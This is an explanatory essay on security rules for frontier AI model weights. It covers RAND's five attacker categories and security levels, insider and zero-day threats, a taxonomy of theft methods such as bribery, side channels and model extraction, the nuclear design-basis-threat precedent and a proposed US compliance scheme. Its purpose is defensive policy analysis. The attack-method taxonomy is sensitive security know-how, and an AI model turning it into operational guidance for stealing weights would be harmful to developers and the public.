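# Should AI developers' security requirements name the attacker they must stop?

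## What it means to set security by naming an attacker

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, keep their trained models in files that someone could copy. Since 2023, researchers and policy groups have proposed judging the protection of those files by the attacker it can stop, from a lone hobbyist to a large state's intelligence service. Under a named-attacker requirement, the developer must be able to stop an attacker with a specified level of money, skill, staff and access. Under an attacker-agnostic requirement, the developer must install a list of measures or provide "reasonable" protection, but the requirement doesn't specify an attacker. The American research organisation RAND (2024) published the best-known scheme of named attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which pairs five categories of attacker with five levels of security.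 Governments, developers and security specialists disagree about whether a binding rule should include such a scheme and who would choose the attacker.

### What a thief would take

The AI models behind chatbots consist mostly of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned. In a frontier model they take up terabytes of storage but would still fit on a handful of hard drives.

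Producing that file is very expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions. A thief who has the weights doesn't need the computing power, training data and accumulated techniques required to build an equivalent model from scratch. According to RAND, the thief needs only hardware to run the model and the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. Running a model of GPT-4's generation costs an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief doesn't get the staff or data to train the next model, but still gets most of the value.

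Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, which is partly why the debate centres on them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Few people need to read the whole file of weights, and moving terabytes out of a network takes time and may attract notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to make covert copying take days or years rather than minutes or hours. But the developer can't keep the weights offline, because paying customers use the model around the clock.

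As long as the company has the only copy, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close an account, and send a fix to every user at once. A thief could remove the refusals and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate business. Nobody can recall the copy afterwards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If someone stole such a model and stripped the safeguards out, most of the people hurt would have no connection with the company at all. (This is an argument about expected harm: the same report knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.)

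A company left to decide for itself may buy too little security, because a theft also harms others. Suppose a security upgrade costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $300 million in lost sales and lost lead, and would cost everyone else $2 billion. The upgrade would save the company $30 million on average, which is less than its price, so a company that counts only its own losses would decline it. Counting everyone's losses, the upgrade would save $230 million, far more than its price. Economists call the $2 billion an externality, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) found this reasoning behind American security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of those chemical sites, and a plant's owner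 has no commercial reason to weigh all of their lives when setting the security budget.

It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to AI. Mitch and colleagues also give the opposing case, which is that frontier developers already want to protect their intellectual property, have money and technical talent, and in several cases have published voluntary security commitments. They weigh this against competition, which gives a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on security a reason to skimp too. They concede that AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent for how a private company's security lapse turns into public harm. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that developers' security will fall short, but any estimate of how far is mostly guesswork.

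### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator who wants a file of model weights to stay on a company's servers could require the company to encrypt the file in storage, issue hardware login keys to everyone who can open it, and cap the amount of data that can leave the network in a day. Security people call each such measure a control, and a rule that specifies the controls is a prescriptive standard. An inspector can check each control in turn. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed American rules for contractors who handle classified information were easier to understand and follow for this reason. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid for real workplaces, and one expert described organisations that complete the steps and then assume they are secure.

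Or she could write a single sentence requiring the company to take reasonable care that nobody steals the file. It wouldn't go out of date when the technology changes, and it leaves room to expect more from a company with a more dangerous model. But the company may find out what "reasonable" required only after a theft, when a court or a regulator looks back. And if people measure reasonable care by what similar companies do, every company can look reasonable even when the whole industry, for the reasons above, spends too little.

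The regulator's remaining option is to describe an opponent. For example, the company must be able to prevent a criminal group of ten skilled people with a million dollars and one bribed employee from copying the file. The company chooses how. If encryption and login keys aren't enough, it will have to cut the number of people with access, redesign the servers, or do something the regulator never thought of. Mitch and colleagues drafted a sample clause of this type for a hypothetical American law, with a much stronger opponent. It would require developers of the riskiest models to keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, taking or tampering with the weights.

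A rule that names an attacker is one kind of outcome-based standard, in which the rule-writer fixes the result and leaves the means to the company. Outcome-based standards don't have to name an attacker, though. The federal programme for high-risk chemical facilities, whose legal authority expired in 2023, set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site work out its own methods. This flexibility helps in an example from Mitch and colleagues, a university building that stores hazardous chemicals for research. Requiring a perimeter fence makes no sense on an open campus, where good locks on one building would do the job. But somebody has to judge whether the locks are good enough, and two auditors may disagree. A small organisation may also have nobody who can write the security plan.

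"Good enough" security also has no meaning without an intruder in mind. A lock that keeps out students will not keep out a professional burglar. If an outcome-based rule names no attacker, an auditor approving a plan has to imagine one, and the company may have imagined a different one. Lists of controls depend on an assumed attacker too, though less visibly, because whoever wrote the list was picturing some kind of break-in. RAND published its assumptions. Its researchers estimated which attacks each category of attacker could carry out, then used those estimates and expert advice to assign controls to each level. A regulator can therefore name an attacker and publish a list as well. Naming the attacker puts the assumption in the text, where other people can dispute it.

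The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set security requirements this way since 1979, using "design basis threats" in its regulations. NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines one as a description of an adversary's type, composition and capabilities, used to design a security system. The description includes details such as the number of attackers and their training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The revised rule in NRC (2007) requires operators to be able to defend against the described adversary "with high assurance". The commission revised the rule to cover coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and cyber threats after Congress told it to consider twelve factors, including the chance that several of a plant's own employees would help the attackers. Each operator plans the defence of its own site,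 subject to the commission's approval, but has no say in which threat it must defend against. To decide how much protection is enough, the NRC monitors intelligence about potential adversaries, and it keeps most of that analysis from the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats it as a fundamental principle that protection should be based on the state's own evaluation of the threat.

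### Insiders and zero-days

A thief has to physically reach nuclear material to steal it, but someone can try to steal an AI model's weights from another continent, or by hiring, bribing or threatening a person who already has access. Two features of these attacks make it harder than it looks to describe the attacker.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, tampers or helps an outside attacker. Hardware login keys don't stop an employee who has been issued one. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company among the ways to get at model weights, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. If a rule names "a criminal group" but doesn't specify whether the group has inside help, it omits a detail that could change the cost of compliance several times over. To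 guard against insiders, the company might have to vet its staff, split up access so that no one person can copy the weights, and watch people it trusts.

The other is the zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Installing updates promptly doesn't help, since no update exists. Defenders have to assume that some of their software already has such flaws and arrange their systems so that exploiting one isn't enough to reach the weights. RAND distinguishes attackers who can find and use an individual zero-day from attackers who have direct access to zero-days at scale, and its experts differed a good deal over how feasible access at scale is.

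Zero-days also show why a budget is a poor description of an attacker. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code on a target's computer through a flaw in Chrome. A criminal group starting from nothing might have to spend that much, but a state that built the tool for an earlier operation can reuse it for much less. If the regulator writes "an attacker who spends up to $500,000", her description fits both of these very different opponents, and the company may prepare for the weaker one.

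### Who picks the attacker

Four positions run through the debate:

- A government or a standards body should name the attacker, as the NRC does for reactors, because the public bears much of the harm and the state has intelligence that companies lack.
- Developers should name their own, as Anthropic did in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which put criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees in scope for one of its security standards, but only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
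- Nobody should name one, because broad protections organised by function hold up against known and unknown threats alike even as technology changes, a merit that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sets out in IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*.
- The strongest state attackers are beyond any single company, so developers can meet them only jointly with government, a view found in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, some of whose authors disclose that they work for a firm that could profit from the recommendations.

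A person can hold more than one of these positions. Someone who wants the government to name a top-tier state attacker may well accept that the government would then have to help, and perhaps wait. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that even developing the option to secure some weights against state-level actors could take years. The camps disagree mainly about three things.

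Compliance is harder to check when a requirement names an attacker than when it lists specific protections. An inspector can see whether employees have login keys, but can only predict whether a foreign intelligence service would fail to get in. RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can.

The categories of attacker may become outdated. RAND scored what each category could do at the time and cautioned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. If a small group can later do what once took a state, a rule that names the small group will either demand far more than its drafters meant or leave the company preparing only for what such a group could do when the rule was written.

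Strict security costs money and slows research. Mitch and colleagues warn that it could also shut out smaller companies and give an advantage to foreign competitors under looser rules. To decide whether the protection is worthwhile, someone has to weigh these drawbacks against a harm that falls largely on strangers and whose size nobody has measured.

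## RAND's five attacker categories and five security levels

RAND first set out its scheme in an interim paper in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the researchers had found 40 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), came out in May and listed 38. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, the lead author said that nothing is ever perfectly secure, so instead of asking whether a system is secure or insecure, as people often do, his team wanted to work out what it takes to stop each class of attacker.

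RAND also had a public reason for defining the levels. General security guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND accepts that this is reasonable for a company whose failures mostly hurt itself. But two companies can follow the same guide and have "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to keep a given attacker out, which matters more when a failure also hurts people outside the company.

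The work took more than a year. The researchers read academic papers, government documents and commercial security reports, interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), and held workshops where the experts could respond to one another in person. Fourteen of the experts held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national security staff, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

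So 14 of the 32 worked for the kind of company whose security is in question, and four more had done so in the past. RAND probably couldn't have avoided this, since few other people know how a frontier developer stores and uses its weights. Still, a regulator who borrows the scheme should know that the industry helped to calibrate it. RAND also warns that the experts disagreed, sometimes significantly, and that including a recommendation in the report doesn't mean all of them supported it.

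### The five attackers

RAND sorts operations rather than organisations. A skilled hacker group falls into one category when it uses the same attack on thousands of companies and into a higher one when it spends months on a single target. Nevo and colleagues call these categories "operational capacity" (OC) and define them as follows:

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
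|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access. The insider starts with significant access |
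| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

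Each row describes the approximate upper limit of a category's capability. OC3, for example, covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten such professionals with such a budget. Each category also includes everything the categories below it can do. The titles are only examples of who might fall into a category, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict.

The top two categories, OC4 and OC5, matter most for anyone drafting a law. Both describe states, but their budgets differ by a factor of a hundred. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that such a nation cares about most. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces, and told 80,000 Hours that most countries can manage OC4 at most. The sample clause from Mitch and colleagues,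 which would have developers keep out "sophisticated nation-state actors", could mean either category. If a company prepared only for OC4 and the regulator meant OC5, each would have a decent argument about whether the company had complied.

### The five levels

Each security level (SL) takes its meaning from the attacker of the same number. The wording of the promise changes on the way up, and people who cite the levels often need the exact words, so here are the definitions from Nevo and colleagues:

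- SL1 is a system that "can likely thwart" amateur attempts.
- SL2 "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts, where the attack is untargeted or takes only moderate effort.
- SL3 "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats.
- SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, the few that the most capable states put first.

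The SL5 wording is much weaker than the rest, because a claim can be plausible without being likely to be true. None of the definitions puts a percentage on "likely" or "most" either, and the percentage matters a great deal to a company that expects repeated attacks. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95 percent of OC4 operations. A company that faces one such operation has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights, but if it faces ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. The nuclear rule described earlier doesn't give a number either, but it requires operators to defend against the named adversary "with high assurance", which is a stronger demand than any of these five. A statute that required "SL4" would adopt RAND's hedged wording as well as its attacker category.

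### From attacks to controls

To decide which controls belong at which level, the researchers began with the attacks. They listed 38 "attack vectors", meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- getting around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy
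- attacks peculiar to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual routes to data, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

The researchers listed a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They also included methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in cases that aren't public. Some methods are very cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

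The researchers then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each of the five categories would be to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1, plus any particular defence that the method is meant to defeat. A method counts as successful if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. The estimates also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to accept the cost and the risk.

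These scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions, so each score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. The researchers overrode an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's claim. They suspect that the scores understate the threat, because only a fraction of attacks become public. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

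In the last step, the scores determine the controls, and a control against a particular method is first required at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. A side-channel attack, for example, extracts secrets from the physical by-products of computing, such as electromagnetic signals that leak from a machine. Nevo and colleagues score it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5, so protection starts at SL4, where the equipment that stores the weights must withstand eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked signals. SL5 adds stronger measures, such as injected noise, artificial time delays and a constant response time from the model. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the company must start an insider threat programme at SL3.

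Under this rule, a method with a 15 percent chance of success counts as infeasible, and the controls against it can wait for a higher level. The scores also measure what an attacker can do to a weakly protected company, so they can be used to identify which attacks a level has to address, but not to judge how well its controls would work. The researchers relied on the experts for that judgment.

Counting scores above 1 as feasible, OC1 attackers can use 10 of the 38 methods, OC2 15, OC3 29, OC4 37 and OC5 all 38. The largest increase is the 14 methods added between OC2 and OC3, while OC5 adds only military takeover. Yet SL5 has a long list of new controls, most of which strengthen defences against methods that OC4 attackers can already use. Going by the scores alone, it would add only defences against military takeover. RAND says its researchers also considered how controls interact and how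 much redundancy a system needs, and settled the lists through repeated consultation "rather than a strict formulaic process". SL5 therefore rests almost entirely on judgement, and it is one of the two levels on which the experts disagreed most deeply.

### Eight methods that only states can use

RAND singles out eight methods that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for the two state categories. The published scores in fact show nine methods with a 1 in each of the first three columns and something higher later on:

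- deliberate backdoors in the algorithms or products that control access
- model extraction, or reconstructing the weights through the model's public interface
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- placing a candidate in a job at the company
- "organizational leverage" attacks, which exploit influence over the company

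Military takeover scores 1 at OC4 and 2 at OC5, and leaving it out gives eight, which is probably how RAND counted. (The report's summary says "about a dozen", which is harder to reconcile.)

The arithmetic matters little, but the list shows what changes when a rule names a state as the attacker. Most of these methods have little to do with hacking in the ordinary sense, and a competent security team at a software company might never have thought about some of them. A company defending against a criminal group can reasonably ignore the chance that an investor is working for a foreign government. But for OC4 attackers, leverage over the organisation scores 3, or roughly even odds, so SL4 includes vetting investors and anyone else in a position of influence.

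### Why insiders share a category with crime syndicates

OC3 is the oddest of the five categories because it combines two very different attackers. One is an outsider, such as a ransomware gang, with money, tools and months to work. The other is an insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, who has none of these but may already have permission to use the weights. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the controls only partly overlap.

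In a fuller explanation to 80,000 Hours, Nevo said he expects outside attackers to begin having zero-days (undiscovered software flaws) at OC3. A zero-day gets the gang past the company's first line of defence, and the employee is already past it, so in both cases the company needs further barriers behind it. The same controls also help against an outsider who steals an employee's login or takes over their laptop, since that outsider looks like an insider on the network.

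Because OC3 groups syndicates with employees, its score for each method is that of whichever attacker is best at it. The score of 4 for finding individual zero-days presumably belongs to the syndicate, and the score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems may well belong to the employee. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker that is better equipped than either one. SL3 in turn contains the controls needed against both, so a developer with excellent reasons to fear syndicates and none to fear its staff would still have to pay for all of them.

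It is plausible, though, that a syndicate could combine its own resources with an insider's access. Bribery and extortion both score 4 at OC3, meaning RAND's experts thought a syndicate would more likely than not succeed at either. SL2, by contrast, doesn't cover insiders, and RAND notes that they are then among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A regulator who chose SL2 as a cheap minimum would leave that risk unaddressed.

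### What a company has to do at each level

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also implemented all the measures in SL1 through SL3. SL1 is the security most firms get from modern cloud services and sensible settings, including multifactor authentication, access logs and regular updates. RAND considers it too weak to reliably stop anyone but the most trivial attackers.

SL2 is mostly good practice applied everywhere, and the main danger is that somebody overlooks a spot. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them with keys held in a dedicated management system, and monitors copies across its network. Staff need hardware login keys for sensitive actions, and only authorised people can enter the guarded data centres. Outside reviewers test the defences, and the company runs a programme for people who report flaws.

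At SL3 the company tries to reduce the number of places where an attack could begin. It stores the weights centrally on dedicated devices, and authorised people work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person. The company sets decoys for intruders, monitors for unusual behaviour, and pays an elite outside team to attack the system. The team has access to the system's design and code, and the exercise includes insider attacks. The company also has to secure its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners, because, as Nevo mentioned, attacks have come in through heating and ventilation systems connected to a building's wifi.

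The company also has to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo's argument for this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees. If all 50 have full access, he told 80,000 Hours, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is almost two-thirds. (The calculation assumes that each employee decides independently, and 98 percent is his illustration rather than a measurement, but the direction is right whatever the numbers.)

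At SL4, the company no longer relies on software at the most critical points. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because an intruder might rewrite a program that did this. Where the technology is available, the company uses confidential computing, in which the processor protects the weights even while the model runs. This wasn't yet ready for production use in mid-2024, when RAND was writing. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies, the skill to discover zero-days itself, and the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want. It also tries to steal the company's own weights, both manually and with automated tools. Employees may face occasional integrity tests. RAND says that this level reduces productivity, convenience and efficiency significantly more than earlier levels do.

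At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and even people with approved access must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody enters unsupervised. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. The protection is equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret compartmented intelligence. Engineers can't plug in an outside device, even when that would be the quickest fix for a critical production fault. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would likely take help from the national security community.

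SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. This is defence in depth, where a thief who gets through one barrier meets another. Suppose each layer fails against one attacker in five. With two layers, one attacker in 25 gets through, with four, one in 625, and with eight, about one in 390,000. These odds hold only if the layers really are independent. If the same administrator can switch off four of them, or the same flawed chip runs in all eight, the company has fewer independent layers than it thinks. RAND justifies the four layers at SL4 by the attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days and to capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. The numbers two, four and eight don't follow from the feasibility scores, so anyone who puts them into a rule should treat them as rules of thumb.

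### One scale for many traits

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access, and RAND says it simplified all of these into a single scale. The categories are points on a continuum, so real attackers can fall between them. A criminal group that put $10 million and 100 people into one theft would match OC4 on both counts, but it would have no legal cover and no power to intercept a country's communications. In such cases, RAND advises choosing the category that fits best and adjusting the defences where the attacker differs. This is sensible advice for a company's security team, but it gives an inspector very little to enforce.

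The scheme also covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It doesn't cover attackers who tamper with a model, poison its training data, or misuse it through the ordinary customer interface. Most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND says a company will have a significantly harder time defending itself if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home.

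The researchers wrote that their benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so the lists of controls were not written to be adopted as law as they stand. Each list estimates the minimum that a system at that level would need, and a company might reach the same goal in a somewhat different way. The researchers left it to others to decide which models need which level. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which reuses the five attacker categories, also presents its framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive".

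A legislator could respect this caution by defining the attackers in the rule and listing the controls in guidance. A company could then depart from the list if it showed that the attacker would still fail.

A newer proposal gives up the single scale. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes an attacker by six attributes, each with its own tiers:

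- technical sophistication
- prior domain knowledge
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Zhang's paper, a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, has a different purpose from RAND's. It covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so theft is not the concern. Zhang considers how a malicious person could use such a model, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or for cyberattacks. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that they can't quietly choose a convenient attacker afterwards.

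In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That wording names an attacker, but it has the problem Zhang describes, because "moderately-resourced" could refer to a budget, a staff or a set of laboratories. Zhang would have the developer specify each of six attributes separately.

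For weight security, a profile of this kind would separate the gang from the disgruntled researcher, who would score high on domain knowledge and low on money and organisation. It would need a seventh attribute for prior access to the target, which doesn't matter when anyone can download the model but is the reason to fear an insider. Even with only three tiers per attribute, the original six would give 729 possible attackers, too many to write a list of controls for each, whereas RAND needed only five lists.

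## The case for a government that names the attacker

RAND's categories don't bind a company until someone decides that it must defeat, say, OC3 or OC4. People who want a government to decide this argue that the public bears much of the harm from a theft, that competition holds security down across the industry, and that companies left alone disagree widely about how much security is enough. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues turned these arguments into a plan for an American regulator. The plan is probably the fullest version of the position, and its details and gaps are equally useful to a legislator.

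### Why the choice might belong to a government

Stealing a model's weights can harm a whole country as well as the people a misused model might injure. Gekker and colleagues point out that an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of another country's technological lead and intensify the race between them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that theft by a rival superpower may be much less dangerous than a public leak of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make bioweapons. A government that thought only about foreign spies could easily forget employees who might leak weights because they believe everyone should have the technology. RAND's categories are cumulative, so a rule that named OC4 would cover these employees too, but a rule that named only "nation-state actors" might not.

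Competition between developers would be an argument for a common rule even if thefts harmed nobody outside the industry. Suppose two rivals could each buy a security upgrade that costs $50 million and prevents $60 million of expected losses. The upgrade also slows research, and a company that upgrades alone loses $40 million in sales to the other. If both upgrade, each gains $10 million. If only one does, it ends up $30 million worse off and its rival $40 million better off. Each company does better by not upgrading, whatever the other does, so neither upgrades. Mitch and colleagues think frontier developers may be in roughly this position, and cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at companies that didn't want to slow down. A common rule helps if each company trusts that its rivals must follow it too.

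That argument supports a binding rule of some kind, but the rule could be a list of controls. The reason to name an attacker is that companies disagree about what their security is for. According to Mitch and colleagues, the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six sources, including a federal catalogue of controls, an accountants' audit standard and RAND's own levels. Some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while others have made no public security commitments.

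These differences can be exaggerated, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied in August 2024 committed the developer to protecting more dangerous models from "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". But two companies could both keep that promise while preparing for attackers whose budgets differ a thousandfold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that wording that leaves developers discretion limits what a regulator can verify. If a government named one attacker, every company would prepare for the same threat and every inspector would check for the same protection.

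Governments also know more about the likely attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that officials could help companies estimate how likely various methods of attack are. One person from industry told them that the government mostly shares technical details, such as the digital traces of a known intruder, which companies can often get for themselves. Executives would get more use from an assessment of which states want their models and how hard those states are trying to get them. Officials could share such an assessment without making anyone act on it, so the case for a binding rule depends on the further claim that even well-informed companies would spend too little. RAND thought so in 2024, writing that sufficient security would require investments "well beyond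 what the default trajectory appears to be" if AI systems improved rapidly.

### The SAFE-AI plan

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security programmes (one table lists eight), from nuclear reactors to payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked for AI developers at the time. The researchers then drew up three hypothetical compliance schemes and a looser option based on cooperation. They don't recommend one over the others. They say strict government standards may be justified if decision-makers expect frontier AI to become catastrophically dangerous, and lighter arrangements may be enough otherwise.

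The strictest scheme is called Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI, or SAFE-AI. Congress would pass a law that turned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Department of Commerce that evaluates models by voluntary agreement, into a regulator. The president would appoint a five-member board, with the Senate's consent, to take the major decisions. The board would sort developers into three tiers by the amount of computation they use to train a model, counted in individual arithmetic operations:

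| Tier | Operations used in training | What the developer must do | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10^26 | Install baseline controls and meet outcome standards for defence against nation-states | Regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10^23 to 10^26 | Plan for and install baseline controls | Yearly audits |
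| 3, low risk | Fewer than 10^23 | Register models and install baseline controls | The developer certifies itself |

The plan combines the kinds of rule described earlier. Every covered developer must implement a list of controls, based on standards from NIST once NIST has written them, and only developers in the top tier must also be able to stop a named attacker. A list that simply adopted today's standards would leave gaps. When the researchers compared 126 of RAND's security measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides, they found no detailed standard for several of them, including hardware techniques for protecting weights, the vetting of investors, and the requirement for four independent security layers. A requirement to stop a named attacker could still oblige a company to find some way to provide the same protection.

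Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the security plan with what people do. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a summary of lesser ones every quarter. Employees could report violations in confidence, with protection against retaliation.

The penetration tests fit a named-attacker requirement particularly well because the testers can imitate the attacker. Staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) or from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would try to break in. Some government teams use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular states. They can also spend longer on a test. CISA once spent eight months on a single civilian agency, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. If the testers failed to break in, that wouldn't prove that a foreign service would fail too, but it would be better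 evidence than a signed checklist.

### One developer, two models

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so training takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which puts the model in Tier 2. The company registers the model, writes a security plan, installs the baseline controls and has an audit every year, but the regulator doesn't ask whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

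A year later the company doubles both numbers. The new model takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which puts it in Tier 1. The company must now explain how it will keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" away from the weights, and a government team tests those defenses. If the team breaks in and copies the weights, the regulator issues a corrective action plan, with a deadline of about 30 days for a critical failure, and its officers meet the company online every month to review progress.

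If the company fixes the problem in time, it returns to good standing without further penalty. If it doesn't, it can face a fine. The illustrative fines run from $100,000 to $500,000 for problems such as missing documents, and up to $10 million for repeatedly failing to install core controls. They start at $10 million for systemic failures or wilful negligence, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the problem lasts. The regulator could also halt the training or deployment of frontier models and publish the company's name.

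In a footnote, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap is $400 million, and the daily fines would take 78 days to reach it. For one with revenue of $500 million, the cap is $10 million, which the opening fine would use up. A $10 million fine would not close the $20 million gap in the earlier example, where a $50 million upgrade saved its owner only $30 million. The power to halt training probably would be enough, since a company falls behind every day it is stopped.

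The corrective period creates a more awkward incentive, because a company can put off an expensive upgrade until an inspector notices, then make it within the deadline and pay no fine. Such leniency suits minor failures like a late form, and Mitch and colleagues found that most of the programmes they studied reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful failures. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so a regulator that wanted protection in place from the first day would have to approve it before training began.

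### Which nation-state?

The SAFE-AI plan's sample clause about "sophisticated nation-state actors" has no qualifier such as "likely" or "most". But in the footnotes, Mitch and colleagues say the baseline controls could generally align with SL3, and the outcome standards would generally seek security consistent with SL3 and SL4. Neither level is meant to stop OC5 operations, and the plan has no other provision for them.

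So a company could fully meet SL4, as the footnote asks, and still break the rule if an OC5 operation stole its weights. The regulator would then have to either punish the company for failing to do something RAND had judged nobody could yet do, or excuse it and show every other company that the clause won't be enforced as written. The clause also bans tampering with the weights, which RAND's levels don't cover.

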